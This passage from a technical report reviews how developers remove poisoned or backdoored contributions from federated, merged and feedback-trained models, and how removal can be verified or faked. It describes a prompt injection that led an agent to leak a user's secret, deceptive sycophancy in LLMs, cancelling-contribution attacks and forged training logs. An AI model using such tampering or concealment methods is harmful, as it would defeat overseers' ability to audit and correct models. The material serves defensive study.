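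In CORDE, Shiina and colleagues demonstrated how a chatbot incident can be investigated inside sealed hardware. A web page tricked their AI agent into sending a user's secret to a stranger, and the message was logged before it was sent. A second agent then read the conversation inside the sealed hardware and reported the cause to the company without repeating the secret. The user could also read the report. This approach requires trust in the hardware and the published code. Logging each message before sending it added only 0.44% to the time the agent's tasks took. CORDE protects the use of a model rather than its training, but a developer that trains on pooled conversations could examine a suspicious conversation in the same way.

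## How can a contribution be taken back out of a merged model?

After an investigation identifies a suspected source, such as an account, a batch of feedback or a fine-tuned model, the developer still has to remove its influence from the shared model. Deleting the source's files doesn't help, because its contribution has already changed the weights. Ideally, the result would be the model that would have existed without that contribution.

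The option that takes the least work is to block the suspected copy and continue training. This works well in the three-copy example. If C leaves after the third round, A and B pull w from 3.5 to 1.75, then to 0.88 and 0.44. But that model has only one weight, so A's and B's data must affect it. In a real network, honest users' data may hardly affect the weights that respond to an attacker's trigger.

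Romandini, Mora and colleagues (2024) found in experiments for their survey *Federated Unlearning* that a federated model does better on data from people who helped train it, and that this advantage fades very slowly after they leave. As mentioned earlier, some backdoors still worked after 120 rounds of training with only honest contributors.

A server with its own clean data could fine-tune the model on it. Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022) tried this on a poisoned digit classifier in *FedRecover*. They needed about 1,000 clean images to match their own method, described below. Fine-tuning worked much worse when the clean images had a different mix of digits from the training data. Federated servers usually have no clean dataset.

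### Rollback

Rollback replaces the current weights with those of an older checkpoint. It needs only a saved copy and takes effect as soon as the developer deploys it, so it is a good emergency measure. Choosing the checkpoint is harder because, as Cao and colleagues point out, a server often can't determine in which round an attack began, and so which checkpoints are clean.

After someone finds a bad output, the developer can look for the checkpoint where it first appeared. They test the middle checkpoint, then the middle of the half that must contain the change, and so on. If the model was updated every five hours for a year, 11 tests are enough, provided the fault persisted once it appeared.

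This search finds when the fault became visible, which may be later than when its cause entered the model. Suppose an alarm goes off in the three-copy example whenever w is above 2.5. It first goes off after the second round, when w is 3. The previous checkpoint, where w is 2, passes the test even though C caused that entire value. Only the first checkpoint is clean. Provenance records are a better guide because they show when the suspect's first contribution entered the model.

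The developer then loses everything the model has learned since that date. At Composer's fastest pace, going back three weeks would discard about 100 updates, including any that fixed earlier faults or made the model safer. A developer can be tempted to limit such losses by not going back far enough, as when OpenAI restored a version of GPT-4o that was also somewhat sycophantic.

If training will continue after a rollback, the developer has to restore both the weights and the optimizer state from the earlier checkpoint, and remove the suspect copy's records from any store that future training will use. Otherwise the model may learn the same fault again.

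### Exact replay

Replay starts from a clean checkpoint and repeats the later training without the suspect contributions. Unlike a plain rollback, it keeps most of what the model learned from the other contributions. Replay is exact if it produces the same weights as training that never included the suspect contributions.

"Without the suspect" can mean more than one thing. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) replays the original training schedule but replaces each deleted example with a dummy that has zero weight. To make this possible, the program records during the original training which examples go into each small batch, the random seed, the size of the learning step and the points at which the optimizer updates the model's weights.

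A developer could instead close the gaps and repack the remaining examples into full batches. This also trains the model without the deleted data, but it produces different weights, just as the three-copy example had two possible results without A. Neither result is wrong, but X argues that the developer has to say which one they are aiming for before anyone can call a removal exact.

X tested the method on Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, by removing a random 5% of its 20,256 training passages. A reference run had access to the deleted passages but gave them no weight in training, while the replay used a copy of the data without them. The two runs matched exactly on all 2,775,208,960 weights and on the optimizer state. A smaller Llama model also passed this test after 400 of its 4,000 training examples were removed. The log for the Pythia run was 4.1 MB, compared with 11.1 GB for a single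 checkpoint.

The replay saved almost no time, though. It took 3,136 seconds, and the original training had taken 3,183. If m deleted examples are scattered at random through a run, they divide it into m + 1 stretches of equal average length. The developer can skip only the first stretch, so the share of the run they have to repeat is about

m / (m + 1)

Deleting one example means replaying half the run on average, deleting 20 means replaying 95%, and deleting 203 means replaying 99.5%. The replay is shorter if all the deleted examples came late in training. In one such test on a smaller Pythia model, X had to repeat only 41% of the steps. Removing the contributions of an attacker who joined last week therefore takes much less computation than removing those of someone who has contributed all year.

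These results require the developer to have kept the log and a clean checkpoint, and to have used software that gives the same numbers every time. All of X's runs used a single GPU. The replay and the reference run also shared most of their code, so an error in that code could have affected both without anyone noticing.

Retraining a federated model requires the phones to take part again, and some of their owners will have left or deleted their data. Repeating the 3,000 rounds of Google's older Japanese keyboard model would take roughly another 38 days. In Google's newer system, the sealed hardware blocks reruns of rounds whose results it has already released.

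With pooled feedback, the developer has all the records, but they include people's reactions to a model that the suspect had already changed. Suppose the two updates of −1 in the second round of the three-copy example are stored complaints from A's and B's users. A replay without C would keep w at 0 through the first round. In the second round, it would apply both complaints, although the replayed model had never done what the users complained about. With C's place left empty, w would end at −0.67.

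In a federated replay, A and B would train again from a w of 0 and correctly send 0. User feedback can't be regenerated this way, because nobody can ask last month's users how they would have reacted to a different model. The developer can either discard all feedback collected after C's contribution went live, which also loses valid lessons, or keep it and accept some error. So even a replay that matches its plan bit for bit may differ from the model that would have existed without C.

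### Approximate replay

Exact replay in a federated system costs the participants as much as the original training, so researchers have looked for ways to reuse the updates that the server saved the first time. An early method was FedEraser, which Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020) introduced in a paper also called *Federated Unlearning*. The server saves everyone's updates from every second round. To remove a contributor, it returns to the initial weights and rebuilds the model from the others' updates:

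1. For the first saved round, the server applies the others' updates unchanged. They are still clean, because the contributor had not yet affected the shared weights.
2. For the next saved round, it sends the rebuilt weights to the remaining contributors, who train on their own data for half as long as they originally did.
3. The server keeps the direction of each new update but gives it the length of the one that the same contributor sent originally.
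4. It averages these corrected updates, applies them to the weights and repeats steps 2 to 4 for the next saved round.

As a formula, the third step is

corrected update = |saved update| × (new update / |new update|)

For example, if a phone's saved update was (3, 4), which has a length of 5, and its new update is (0, 2), the corrected update is (0, 5).

Running half as many rounds, with half as much training in each, should make the process four times as fast as full retraining. In tests with 20 contributors, it was 3.4 to 4.8 times as fast. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of object pictures, the rebuilt model was 56.2% accurate, about half a percentage point lower than a fully retrained one. When Liu and colleagues added up the saved updates without correcting them, rebuilding took a fraction of a second, but accuracy fell to 40.8%.

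FedEraser's weakness is that it reuses the lengths of the old updates. In the three-copy example, A's second update had a length of 1 only because C had moved w to 2. Without C, A's update should be 0, but FedEraser would scale even a tiny random update up to a length of 1. The error is probably smaller when one contributor in 20 leaves, since each has less effect on the others.

FedRecover, the method that Cao and colleagues proposed, corrects the length as well as the direction. It also spares the phones most of the work, because the server estimates what each remaining contributor would have sent:

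estimated update = saved update + H · (new w − old w)

Here old w is the shared weight in that round of the original training, and new w is the one in the same round of the rebuilt training. H describes how strongly the contributor's update changes when the weights change. In the three-copy example, each copy sends half the distance to its target, so H is −1/2. A's saved update for the third round is −1.5, from a time when w was 3. In the rebuilt training w is 0, so the estimate is

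−1.5 + (−1/2) · (0 − 3) = 0

which is exactly what A would have sent. The server can work out H by asking A for one real update. In the second round, A sent −1 when w was 2. If it now sends 0 when w is 0, its update has gone up by 1 while w has gone down by 2.

For a real network, H would be too large to write out, as with influence functions, so the server estimates only the product of H and the change in the weights. It bases this estimate on the latest rounds in which the phones sent real updates. Errors would build up if the server relied on estimates for too long, so it asks for real updates in the first 20 rounds, every tenth round after that and the last five, as well as whenever an estimate looks suspiciously large. In a run of 2,000 rounds, each phone therefore has to train in at least 222 and can skip at most 88.9% of the rounds.

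Cao and colleagues came close to this limit. In one test, 40 of the 100 contributors had planted a backdoor in a digit classifier, and the backdoor worked every time. After the server used FedRecover to remove those contributors, the backdoor worked 1% of the time, and the model misread 7% of ordinary digits. Full retraining gave the same two figures, but FedRecover saved the phones 88% of the work on average. When the server used only the saved updates and no estimates, the models were hardly better than random guessing.

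The saving is relative to a rather slow form of retraining, in which each phone processes one small batch of data per round. When the phones processed 50 batches per round, full retraining needed 35% less communication than FedRecover but over 30 times as much computation. Cao and colleagues also estimate that FedRecover would need 100 TB of storage for a million phones that each take part in 100 rounds, even for the small image model ResNet-20.

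The FedRecover paper proves that the recovered model approaches the retrained one if the loss is bowl-shaped and the estimates of H are accurate. The one-weight example meets both conditions, but neural networks generally don't meet the first. Neither FedEraser nor FedRecover works with secure aggregation, because both need each contributor's individual updates.

Developers cannot count on FedEraser's fourfold speed-up, which later tests did not reproduce. *FedUP* (Nan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) measured how long several methods took to achieve the desired amount of forgetting. On CIFAR-10, FedEraser took 1,587 seconds and full retraining took only 936. On news articles, FedEraser was somewhat faster, taking 635 seconds compared with 859 for full retraining.

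Their own method, FedUP, took about six seconds on either task because it doesn't rebuild the model. The remaining contributors run their data through the existing network, leaving out whatever the model should forget. They cluster the resulting activations and send the server the cluster centres, with noise added for privacy. The server then inserts a small filter just before the network's final layers and trains only this filter, using the centres.

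On CIFAR-10, the filtered model was 57% accurate on the data it was meant to keep, compared with 58% for a retrained model. Both were about 3% accurate on the data they were meant to forget, which came from a contributor whose labels were deliberately wrong.

FedUP's filter leaves the original weights unchanged. Nan and colleagues present this as an advantage because the server can restore the forgotten knowledge by removing the filter, which would be useful if it had excluded an honest contributor by mistake. With a backdoor, this is a risk because the backdoor is still in the model and anyone who obtains the files can also remove the filter. FedUP is better seen as a quick way to contain a fault while a proper replay runs.

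### Editing the weights directly

It is tempting to skip the replay and simply subtract whatever the suspect added. In the three-copy example, C sent 6 and 5 in the first two rounds, and the server divided each by three. Taking both out of the current w gives

3 − 11/3 = −0.67

but without C, w would have stayed at 0. The missing 0.67 is A's and B's reaction to C. In the second round they sent −1 each to pull w back, and the subtraction removes C's push while leaving their pull in place.

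The error grows with every round. After three rounds the subtraction gives −1.67, and after 100 rounds about −131, although w has never gone above 4. C keeps pushing w and the others keep pulling it back, so subtracting all of C's pushes leaves 99 rounds of the others' pull uncancelled. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Federated Unlearning*, call the underlying problem knowledge permeation, meaning that each round passes what one participant taught to all the others, who build on it.

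Some methods subtract the contribution anyway and then repair the damage. Nan and colleagues describe a 2022 method that subtracts the contributor's past updates and then trains the damaged model to imitate the original model's answers. If the training inputs don't contain a backdoor's trigger, the original model's answers won't show the backdoor behavior. The experiments on subliminal learning give some reason for caution, however, because the damaged model is closely related to the one it imitates.

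Another approach is to run the training backwards. Ordinary training lowers the loss on a contributor's data, so the developer can try to undo it by raising that loss. Without some limit, this soon overshoots. If C reverses its own update when w is 3.5, w moves to −0.75, which is past the correct answer of 0. A second reversed step takes it to −7.1. C's loss can rise forever, so it doesn't show where to stop.

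*Federated Unlearning: How to Efficiently Erase a Client in FL?* (Halimi, Kadhe and colleagues, 2022) handles this by keeping the weights within a permitted region during the reversed training. The remaining contributors then train for a few ordinary rounds to repair the model. In the example, A and B would bring w from −0.75 to −0.38 and then to −0.19. The method needed 5 to 24 times less communication than full retraining, though it was slower than retraining in Nan and colleagues' timings on CIFAR-10.

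The departing contributor runs the reversed training. This arrangement suits someone who wants their data out of the model, but an attacker has no reason to run it properly.

More recent methods try to limit the damage to what the model learned from other contributors. *FedCARE* (2026), for instance, checks for conflicts between the removal and the knowledge that should stay. After it removed individual training examples on CIFAR-10, the model was 82.21% accurate on the remaining examples, compared with 82.52% after retraining.

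Task vectors offer a third kind of edit, which doesn't require the contributor's saved updates. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on examples of the unwanted behaviour, works out the resulting task vector τ, and subtracts it from the shared model:

new w = w − λ · τ

Researchers have used this method to make language models less toxic. But the vector is only a stand-in, because it shows how a model would learn the behaviour from the developer's examples, which may differ from how the shared model learned it from the suspect. If λ is too small, some of the behaviour remains, and if it is too large, other abilities suffer.

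*Unmerge* (September 2026) proposes a method that doesn't require making a separate vector. The method learns which part of the fine-tuned model's own task vector relates to the material to be forgotten, then subtracts that part. It uses statistics computed from the data but doesn't train the model on that data again.

Pawlak and colleagues found that subtracting a stand-in vector from merged image models did little against unknown backdoors. In one test, the subtraction lowered accuracy on ordinary images only from 85.9% to 85.5%, so the main problem was that it left most of the backdoor in place.

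### Taking one model out of a merge

Subtraction does work for a one-off merge of finished models, because none of them was influenced by the others during training. If the merge was a weighted sum, subtracting C's weighted task vector, λ_C · τ_C, gives exactly the weights the merge would have had without C. If the three copies had trained for one round and stopped, their merged w would be 2, C's share would be 6/3 = 2, and subtracting it would give the correct result, 0.

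Because the weights are identical, the behaviour is too, including any odd effects of combining C's model with the others. This holds for networks of any size, and the process takes seconds.

The result is exact only if the values of λ stay fixed. Developers often choose these values by testing the merged model on sample data, and the best values may have been different without C, so they should choose them again after a removal. They may also need to rescale the remaining contributions. If they take A out of the merge above, w remains at 2, but a plain average of B and C would be 3.

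Many popular merging methods don't simply add up the models' changes. TIES-merging, for example, uses the sign of the total change to each weight to decide whether to raise or lower it, then averages only the changes in that direction. Suppose three models would change a weight by +1, +2 and −4. The total is negative, so only the third model counts and the merged change is −4. Subtracting −4 to remove the third model would leave a change of 0, but merging only the first two models gives +1.5.

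*Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale* (2025) points out that this dependence between the models makes exact removal difficult. A developer who has kept the base model and all the task vectors can still remove a suspect model exactly by merging again without it. This is usually quick, and much safer than correcting the merged weights. If the developer has trained the merged model further, neither subtracting the suspect model's task vector nor merging again is enough, because the later training depended partly on the suspect model. The developer would have to merge again and then repeat that training.

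### What works on large language models

For large language models, the evidence is strongest for rollback, linear subtraction from a one-off merge, and exact replay. The first two work at any model size, because rollback only copies weights and subtraction is simple arithmetic. Exact replay has worked on a language model with 2.8 billion weights, using one GPU and fixed training text.

The evidence for the approximate federated methods comes from much smaller models. The FedEraser and FedRecover tests used small networks for data such as digits, pictures and shopping records. FedUP's tests included TinyBERT, a small language model, but only for sorting news articles by topic.

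Many papers also study how to make language models "unlearn" particular facts or texts, often with reversed training. X notes that reversed training can destabilise these models, and that researchers have developed gentler versions of it. Most of this work aims to change what a model says rather than to reproduce the model that would have existed without certain data. That might be enough for an overseer who wants a chatbot to stop giving one dangerous answer, but it is less suitable for removing an attacker's contributions, which may have had effects nobody has noticed yet.

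None of the experiments in this section removed a contribution from a model that had learned from its users' reactions, as Composer does. For such a model, the safest choice is probably to return to a checkpoint from before the contribution and retrain on feedback the contribution can't have affected.

### Wrong lists and repeated requests

All the selective methods start from a list of suspects, and the list may be wrong. Cao and colleagues tested FedRecover with lists that missed up to half of the attackers or wrongly included up to half of the honest contributors. The recovered models were nearly always as accurate as models fully retrained using the same list. The exception was when the server combined contributions by plain averaging and the list missed 40% or more of the attackers.

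This is good evidence that FedRecover adds little error of its own, but it doesn't show that a bad list is harmless, because the retrained models included the same attackers. In the earlier example, where 150 sessions had taught the model a habit, removing only 50 of them would leave its behaviour unchanged, however exact the removal. Attackers missing from the list can also send new poisoned updates whenever the server asks for real updates. But when Cao and colleagues let these attackers send stronger updates to make up for those who had been removed, the backdoor's success rate in the digit classifier stayed low.

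Wrongly removing an honest contributor does more harm when their data are unusual. In the digit experiments, many contributors had similar images, so the remaining images could make up for the missing ones. In a fleet where only one robot has learned to brew tea, removing its contributions could remove the skill. Ng and colleagues warn that losing somebody with rare data can affect the whole model disproportionately. It therefore makes sense to store the old checkpoint securely until the accused contributor has had a chance to object, unless the removal is due to a privacy request.

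Each of those old checkpoints saved after the suspect's first contribution still contains its influence, so a later rollback could bring the fault back. The developer should mark these checkpoints as contaminated, and delete them if somebody has asked for their data to be erased. X makes a similar point about backups and caches, which a replay doesn't change.

When many people ask to leave, handling their requests together takes far less computing. By the formula above, removing one randomly chosen example means repeating half the run on average, so 20 requests handled one at a time would take as much computing as ten full runs. A single replay for all 20 would take 95% of one run, but the first person would have to wait until the twentieth has asked. For a suspected attack, the developer can roll back at once and leave the replay for the next batch.

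### When the removal request is the attack

An attacker can also misuse the removal process. Ng and colleagues warn that malicious participants could ask a server to forget their data to weaken the model, or to remove examples it needs to recognise a particular class. For instance, a group of accounts might supply many of the corrections that taught a coding model to avoid a certain security hole, then all ask for those corrections to be forgotten. Ng and colleagues give no measurements, so it is hard to say how well this would work.

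A more devious version of the attack would hide a harmful contribution by adding another that cancels it. Suppose a fourth copy, D, with a target of −12, joins the three-copy example. In the first round C sends 6 and D sends −6, which cancel, so w stays at 0, and the same happens in every later round. An auditor who compared checkpoints would find no change. Then D's owner asks the developer to erase D's contributions. The developer replays the training without them, and w moves toward 4, just as it did when C was the only outlier. The developer has carried out the attack by granting a legitimate request, and more exact removal makes the attack more reliable.

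Attackers can also use removal requests to waste the developer's resources. A request takes a minute to send, but granting it can mean repeating half a training run. If the server needs new rounds of updates to repair the model, an attacker who is still taking part can send poisoned updates or, as Ng and colleagues note, resend outdated ones.

Batching the requests limits the waste. To guard against the other attacks, the developer should treat the model produced by a removal as a new release, with its own version number and the full set of safety tests, even if nothing was added. If the tests find a new fault, the developer should next investigate the contributors whose influence the removed data had been cancelling out. In the example, that would be C, whose updates the server should still have on file.

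## How can anyone check that the removal worked?

After a removal, a developer may claim that the unwanted behaviour is gone, that the contribution no longer influences the model, or that it followed the procedure it promised. Each claim needs its own evidence, because none guarantees the others.

FedUP's filter, for example, can block a backdoor that is still in the weights. An exact replay without 50 of the 150 sessions removes the influence of those 50 but leaves the habit in place. A developer can follow an approximate procedure correctly and still leave some influence behind. It can also skip the promised replay, quietly fine-tune the model until the trigger stops working, and pass the same behavioural test.

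### Testing the behaviour

If investigators know the trigger, they can add it to new inputs and count the bad outputs. If 300 triggered inputs produce no bad outputs, the rate of bad outputs is below 1% with 95% confidence (the 3/n rule). Investigators should also test variations and pieces of the trigger, since a piece can work as a backdoor on its own.

A trigger's success rate need not fall to zero after a successful removal, because some triggers work even when nobody has planted a backdoor. It is therefore best to compare the repaired model with one retrained without the contribution, or preferably with several retrained from different seeds. If the trigger works much less often on the repaired model than on any of these, the repaired model may have learned to avoid the trigger instead of behaving as if it had never seen it.

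Habits such as flattery are harder to test because they have no fixed wrong answer. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) studied two reasoning models of 32 billion weights that answered factual questions correctly when asked neutrally, but often endorsed a user's wrong answer when instructed to please the user. One removal method, which only makes the bad answers less likely, cut this deception in one model from 66.6% to 2.5% of test questions. But of 25 program-flagged answers that the researchers checked, 20 no longer contained the false statement but kept the flattering tone.

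Another method trained the models to answer as they would without the pressure. Deception fell below 3% in both models, and their scores in mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed. However, they now ignored harmless instructions. When asked to keep 30 secrets, such as a surprise party, each model kept two, down from 27 and 28 before the training. A test of the removal should therefore also check related behaviour that ought to stay the same. Tang and Khanna's own method, which trains the model to acknowledge the pressure and then answer honestly, largely avoided this damage.

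### Membership inference

Membership inference means using a model's behaviour to judge whether a particular record was in its training data. Models usually have a lower loss on text they were trained on, so the simplest test compares the loss on the removed records with the loss on unseen records, which were never in the training data. Researchers often summarise the result as an AUC, the probability that the test ranks a random removed record as more likely to be training data than a random unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and many papers treat it as a sign that the removal worked.

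That is true only if the two sets of records are otherwise alike. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, tested this by fine-tuning two small language models and then retraining them without 200 of the records. Retraining removes the records exactly, so the AUC should be about 0.5. It was about 0.5 on one collection of texts, but on the other it fell as low as 0.122. The removed books had probably been in the base models' original training data and the comparison books had not, so the test was detecting that difference instead of traces of the fine-tuning. In one of the failed cases, choosing comparison books from the same pool as the removed ones moved the AUC from 0.257 to 0.523.

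They then used a combination of model and texts that had passed this check to judge three approximate removal methods. To pass, a model needed an AUC between 0.45 and 0.55 on the membership test, a change concentrated on the removed records, and little loss of quality elsewhere. No version they tested met all three requirements. Some models passed the membership test only because the removal had damaged them so badly that they did poorly on everything.

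The permitted range should also depend on the size of the contribution. With 200 removed records and 300 comparison records, as in that study, chance alone would put the AUC at least 0.05 away from 0.5 in about one test in 17. With 1,000 records in each group, that would happen in only about one test in 9,000, so an AUC of 0.55 would be strong evidence that some of the contribution remained.

Averages can hide a few records that still leave clear traces in the model. If ten of 1,000 removed records remain perfectly recognisable and the rest have become indistinguishable from unseen ones, the AUC is only 0.505. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) found that attacks tailored to each record are much stronger than the usual ones, so the usual attacks make removal look better than it is. It also found that removing some records can make the remaining ones easier to recognise.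 *Statistical Roughness-Informed Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports a more informative figure than the AUC, the share of removed records that a test correctly identifies while wrongly flagging 1% of unseen ones. As in the search for attackers, most of the flagged records can still be false alarms if removed records are rare.

The investigator should also run the same test before the removal. If the test couldn't detect the contribution then, a score of 0.5 afterwards isn't evidence that the removal worked. In Google's keyboard system, the test would probably miss a single phone's contribution even before the removal, because the system uses differential privacy.

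Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, test the removal method rather than one repaired model. Their program repeatedly trains a model with a random half of some candidate batches, removes that half, and guesses from the resulting model which batches were used. It then uses the number of correct guesses to calculate a lower bound on ε, a measure of how much the removal leaves behind. If ε is zero, the repaired model is statistically indistinguishable from one that never saw the data. In general, no outcome is more than e^ε times as likely with the repaired model as with one that never saw the data.

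On image and text data, methods with a mathematical guarantee had very small bounds. Methods without one often had bounds above 50, which is no meaningful protection, since e⁵⁰ is about 5 × 10²¹. The methods that failed included raising the loss on the removed data and continuing to train on the rest. The audit needs many training runs, so it suits a developer choosing a removal method better than one responding to an incident.

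### Planted markers

A contributor can make the check easier by planting a marker before training, such as a few images with an unusual pattern and a deliberately wrong label. If the model still gives that label to images with that pattern after the removal, some of the contribution probably remains.

Suppose there are ten possible labels, and a model that never saw the marker picks the planted label 10% of the time. The contributor tests 30 marked images and flags the model if at least ten get the planted label. This test would wrongly flag a clean model about once in 2,000 tries, and would almost always flag a model in which the marker still worked 80% of the time. But if a partial removal had reduced the marker's success rate to 20%, the test would fail to flag the model 94% of the time.

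A marker of this kind is a small backdoor, so *VeriFi* (2022), an early system that lets departing contributors check a federated model, also includes markers based on examples that only one contributor has. A dishonest developer could still remove the marker and leave everything else. Sarmasarkar and colleagues cite a 2024 study showing that developers can cheat backdoor-based checks.

Attackers have no reason to plant markers to help investigators. An auditor could instead open several ordinary accounts, contribute marked feedback through them and later ask the developer to remove it. This would test whether the developer's removal process works in general, but not whether it removed a particular attacker's influence.

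### When removed behaviour comes back

Some removals pass their tests and then fail after a little more training. Tang and Khanna fine-tuned their repaired models on ten examples of the old deception. In the models repaired with the method that had made them ignore harmless instructions, this raised the share of test questions with a deceptive-looking answer from 1.1% to 65.2% in one model and from 4.9% to 82.5% in the other. Their own method was about as fragile. Examples about questions outside the removed data worked just as well.

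By contrast, 100 steps of training on honest answers left the removal nearly intact, with rates of 2.2% and 5.8%. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) similarly found that dangerous knowledge came back after training on a few related samples but not after training on unrelated ones. Blocking the original source is therefore not enough for a model that keeps learning from its users. If the reward still favours flattery, or an attacker has a second account, the next update may contain the ten examples needed to restore the behaviour.

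Rapid relearning suggests that removal methods often suppress a behaviour instead of erasing it. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) traces the problem to methods that mainly change the strongest directions in a model's activations, because further training can easily reverse those changes. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), nearly all of a model's performance on questions about biological hazards returned after 200 training steps, and none of the methods tested prevented this.

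Resistance to relearning can also be misleading evidence that the removal worked. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained 11 repaired versions of a language model with eight billion weights. Two regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy on the forgotten material. Others regained little, but only because the removal had ruined the model's general behaviour.

Compression can also undo a removal without any training. Developers often quantize a model before release, which means storing each weight with fewer bits, so that it can take only a limited number of values. If the permitted values are multiples of 0.1 and a removal changes a weight from 0.34 to 0.31, both round to 0.3, and the change disappears in the compressed model.

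*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that compressing weights to 4 bits brought back removed knowledge, while 8 bits made little difference. Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, traced this failure to small weight changes. The gap between permitted 4-bit values was 47 to 828 times the typical change made by the removal methods they tested. The methods whose effects survived compression had mostly removed very little knowledge.

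The problem has partial solutions. Sadhu and colleagues concentrate the changes in a small part of the network and make each one large enough to survive rounding. The method in *KUDA* (2026) also kept working after rounding to 4 bits. The method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) did too for books, but its score for remembered news still rose by nine points.

An exact replay avoids both problems. If its weights are the same as those of a model that never had the contribution, compression and further training will affect both models in the same way. After any other kind of removal, the developer should test the compressed version that users will get, and briefly retrain a separate copy to see whether the fault returns. The developer should also give the same retraining to a model that never had the fault for comparison, since any model can eventually learn bad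 behavior.

### Can a developer fake a removal?

A developer could give an auditor the model's final weights and claim to have retrained it without the removed contribution. Thudi, Jia and colleagues argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) that weights alone can't prove this, because different data can produce the same weights.

In the first round of the three-copy example, C's update moved w to 2. Three other copies that each sent 2 would have produced the same w, so an auditor who sees only that w is 2 can't tell whether C took part.

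A training log doesn't prove that the removal worked. Most training computes each step from the average gradient of a small batch of examples. A dishonest developer can find every batch that contains the unwanted record, search for other examples with almost the same average gradient, and list those in the log instead. The checkpoints don't change, but the record no longer appears in the log. Thudi and colleagues call this forging.

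They tried forging on a small digit classifier. For each training step, their program drew many random batches that didn't contain the record and kept the one that came closest to reproducing the real next checkpoint. With batches of 1,000 images, the remaining error was about 10⁻⁶. Larger batches made forging easier because each example mattered less. They conclude that a developer can't prove a removal with the resulting weights, and can only offer evidence that it ran a particular procedure.

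It is less clear whether forging would fool a careful auditor. Baluta and colleagues argued that a rerun with the original software, hardware and random seeds should match exactly, so any error is a sign of cheating. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, consider this too strict when the original hardware isn't available. But they found that forged steps usually stand out. When the forger had to replace a whole batch, the errors were at least 10,000 times as large as ordinary rounding differences in most number formats, and at least 100 times as large in a low-precision one.

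Replacing a single example was sometimes much less noticeable. But the forger has to replace it every time it appears, and the errors varied greatly during training. So the contribution of one phone among thousands is probably easier to hide than that of a robot that supplied a third of the data.

The auditor also has to decide how much error to allow. For a small digit classifier, Suliman and colleagues saw rounding differences of about 10⁻⁸ on the same type of GPU, but up to 10⁻⁶ between two types. An auditor who allowed for the larger difference would accept errors about as large as those Thudi and colleagues achieved. All the models in this dispute had fewer than six million weights, so it is hard to say how forging would work on a large language model.

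*The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves that data able to forge a single step are rare, which is somewhat reassuring, but it leaves open whether an attacker could let errors through at one step and correct them later. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes zero-knowledge proofs of removal that resist two known forging methods.

An auditor who has kept the old weights and a hash of the original log has a better chance of detecting forgery. A forger changes the description of the training but not the model, so the supposedly retrained weights would be identical or nearly identical to the old ones. That would be suspicious after a long replay, because training amplifies small differences. This doesn't help if the developer falsified the log from the start.

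### Verifiable federated unlearning

In federated learning, the people who want proof of removal usually can't see the server's records. Nguyen, Tuler de Oliveira and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning*, propose a framework called VeriFUL for organising the checks. Its goals are that the removal is complete, prompt and correctly carried out, that it leaves other participants' contributions alone, and that the server can reverse it. The framework compares four kinds of evidence:

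| Evidence | What it can support | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic proofs | The server followed the procedure | Large, slow proofs that scale badly to big models |
| Trusted hardware | The intended program started in a sealed area | Limited memory, and trust in the hardware |
| A shared ledger | Nobody has altered the record of the removal | Storage and delay, with no proof that the computation was right |
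| Tests of the finished model | Little of the contribution seems to be left | No proof that the server ran the procedure |

VeriFUL usefully separates complete removal from correct procedure, but it is an untested design illustrated with an imagined hospital example. It rates overhead only in words such as "high" and "moderate". One of its suggested tests looks wrong for many cases because it requires a large drop in performance on the removed data, for instance more than 90%. If a hospital's scans resemble those of other hospitals, a model that never saw them should still read them well. A server could then pass the test by damaging the model, so the other test that Nguyen and colleagues suggest, comparison with a retrained model, is better.

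Goswami, Islam and Yeafi (2026) built and tested a system in *PrivEraserVerify*. The server saves selected rounds, rebuilds the model without the departing participant's updates, and adds noise to hide what remains. Each participant hides a "fingerprint" in its updates before any removal. After the removal, the participant checks whether the model still responds to the fingerprint, and accepts the removal if the response is below a set threshold.

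| Task | Retraining | FedEraser | PrivEraserVerify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object pictures | 1,807 s | 1,034 s | 993 s |
| Handwriting | 1,452 s | 517 s | 475 s |
| Chest X-rays | 2,706 s | 1,434 s | 1,317 s |

It was 1.8 to 3.1 times as fast as retraining, but only 4–8% faster than FedEraser. The noise reduced accuracy on the object pictures by 1.2% to 5.1%, depending on how much the server added.

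The evidence that the verification works is much thinner. The fingerprint was gone after every reported removal, but Goswami and colleagues don't report testing a server that only pretended to remove the contribution, so it is unknown how often the check would miss a fraud. The added noise might also erase a faint fingerprint before it erases everything else the participant taught the model. Goswami and colleagues simulated 100 participants on one server and left cryptographic assurance to future work.

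Proof of removal can expose the removed data. *Verifiably Forgotten?* (2025) describes an auditor who follows the rules but uses the submitted proofs to reconstruct the removed examples. The difference between the model before and after a removal also contains information about that data, so the developer should limit who can see both versions.

### What the bad checkpoint left behind

Even a perfect repair changes only one set of weights. While the bad checkpoint was in use, other teams may have merged it into their models, trained adapters on it or used its answers to train a smaller model. Nguyen and colleagues count a removal as complete only if the influence is also gone from the other participants' local models.

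Suppose somebody merged the three-copy model at w = 3.5 with another model at 0, giving each a λ of one half. The result is 1.75, and it stays at 1.75 after the developer repairs the original. If the merge was a weighted sum and nobody has trained the result further, its owner can correct it exactly:

new merged w = old merged w + λ · (repaired w − bad w)

If C's removal brings the original to 0, this gives 1.75 + ½ · (0 − 3.5) = 0. A model with later training needs a replay from the merge onwards. A stopgap is to add the original removal's weight changes to the later model. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning* found that doing this to fine-tuned descendants reduced the forgotten knowledge again, even in models that had since been trained on it. This takes very little computation but is presumably as easy to reverse as the first removal.

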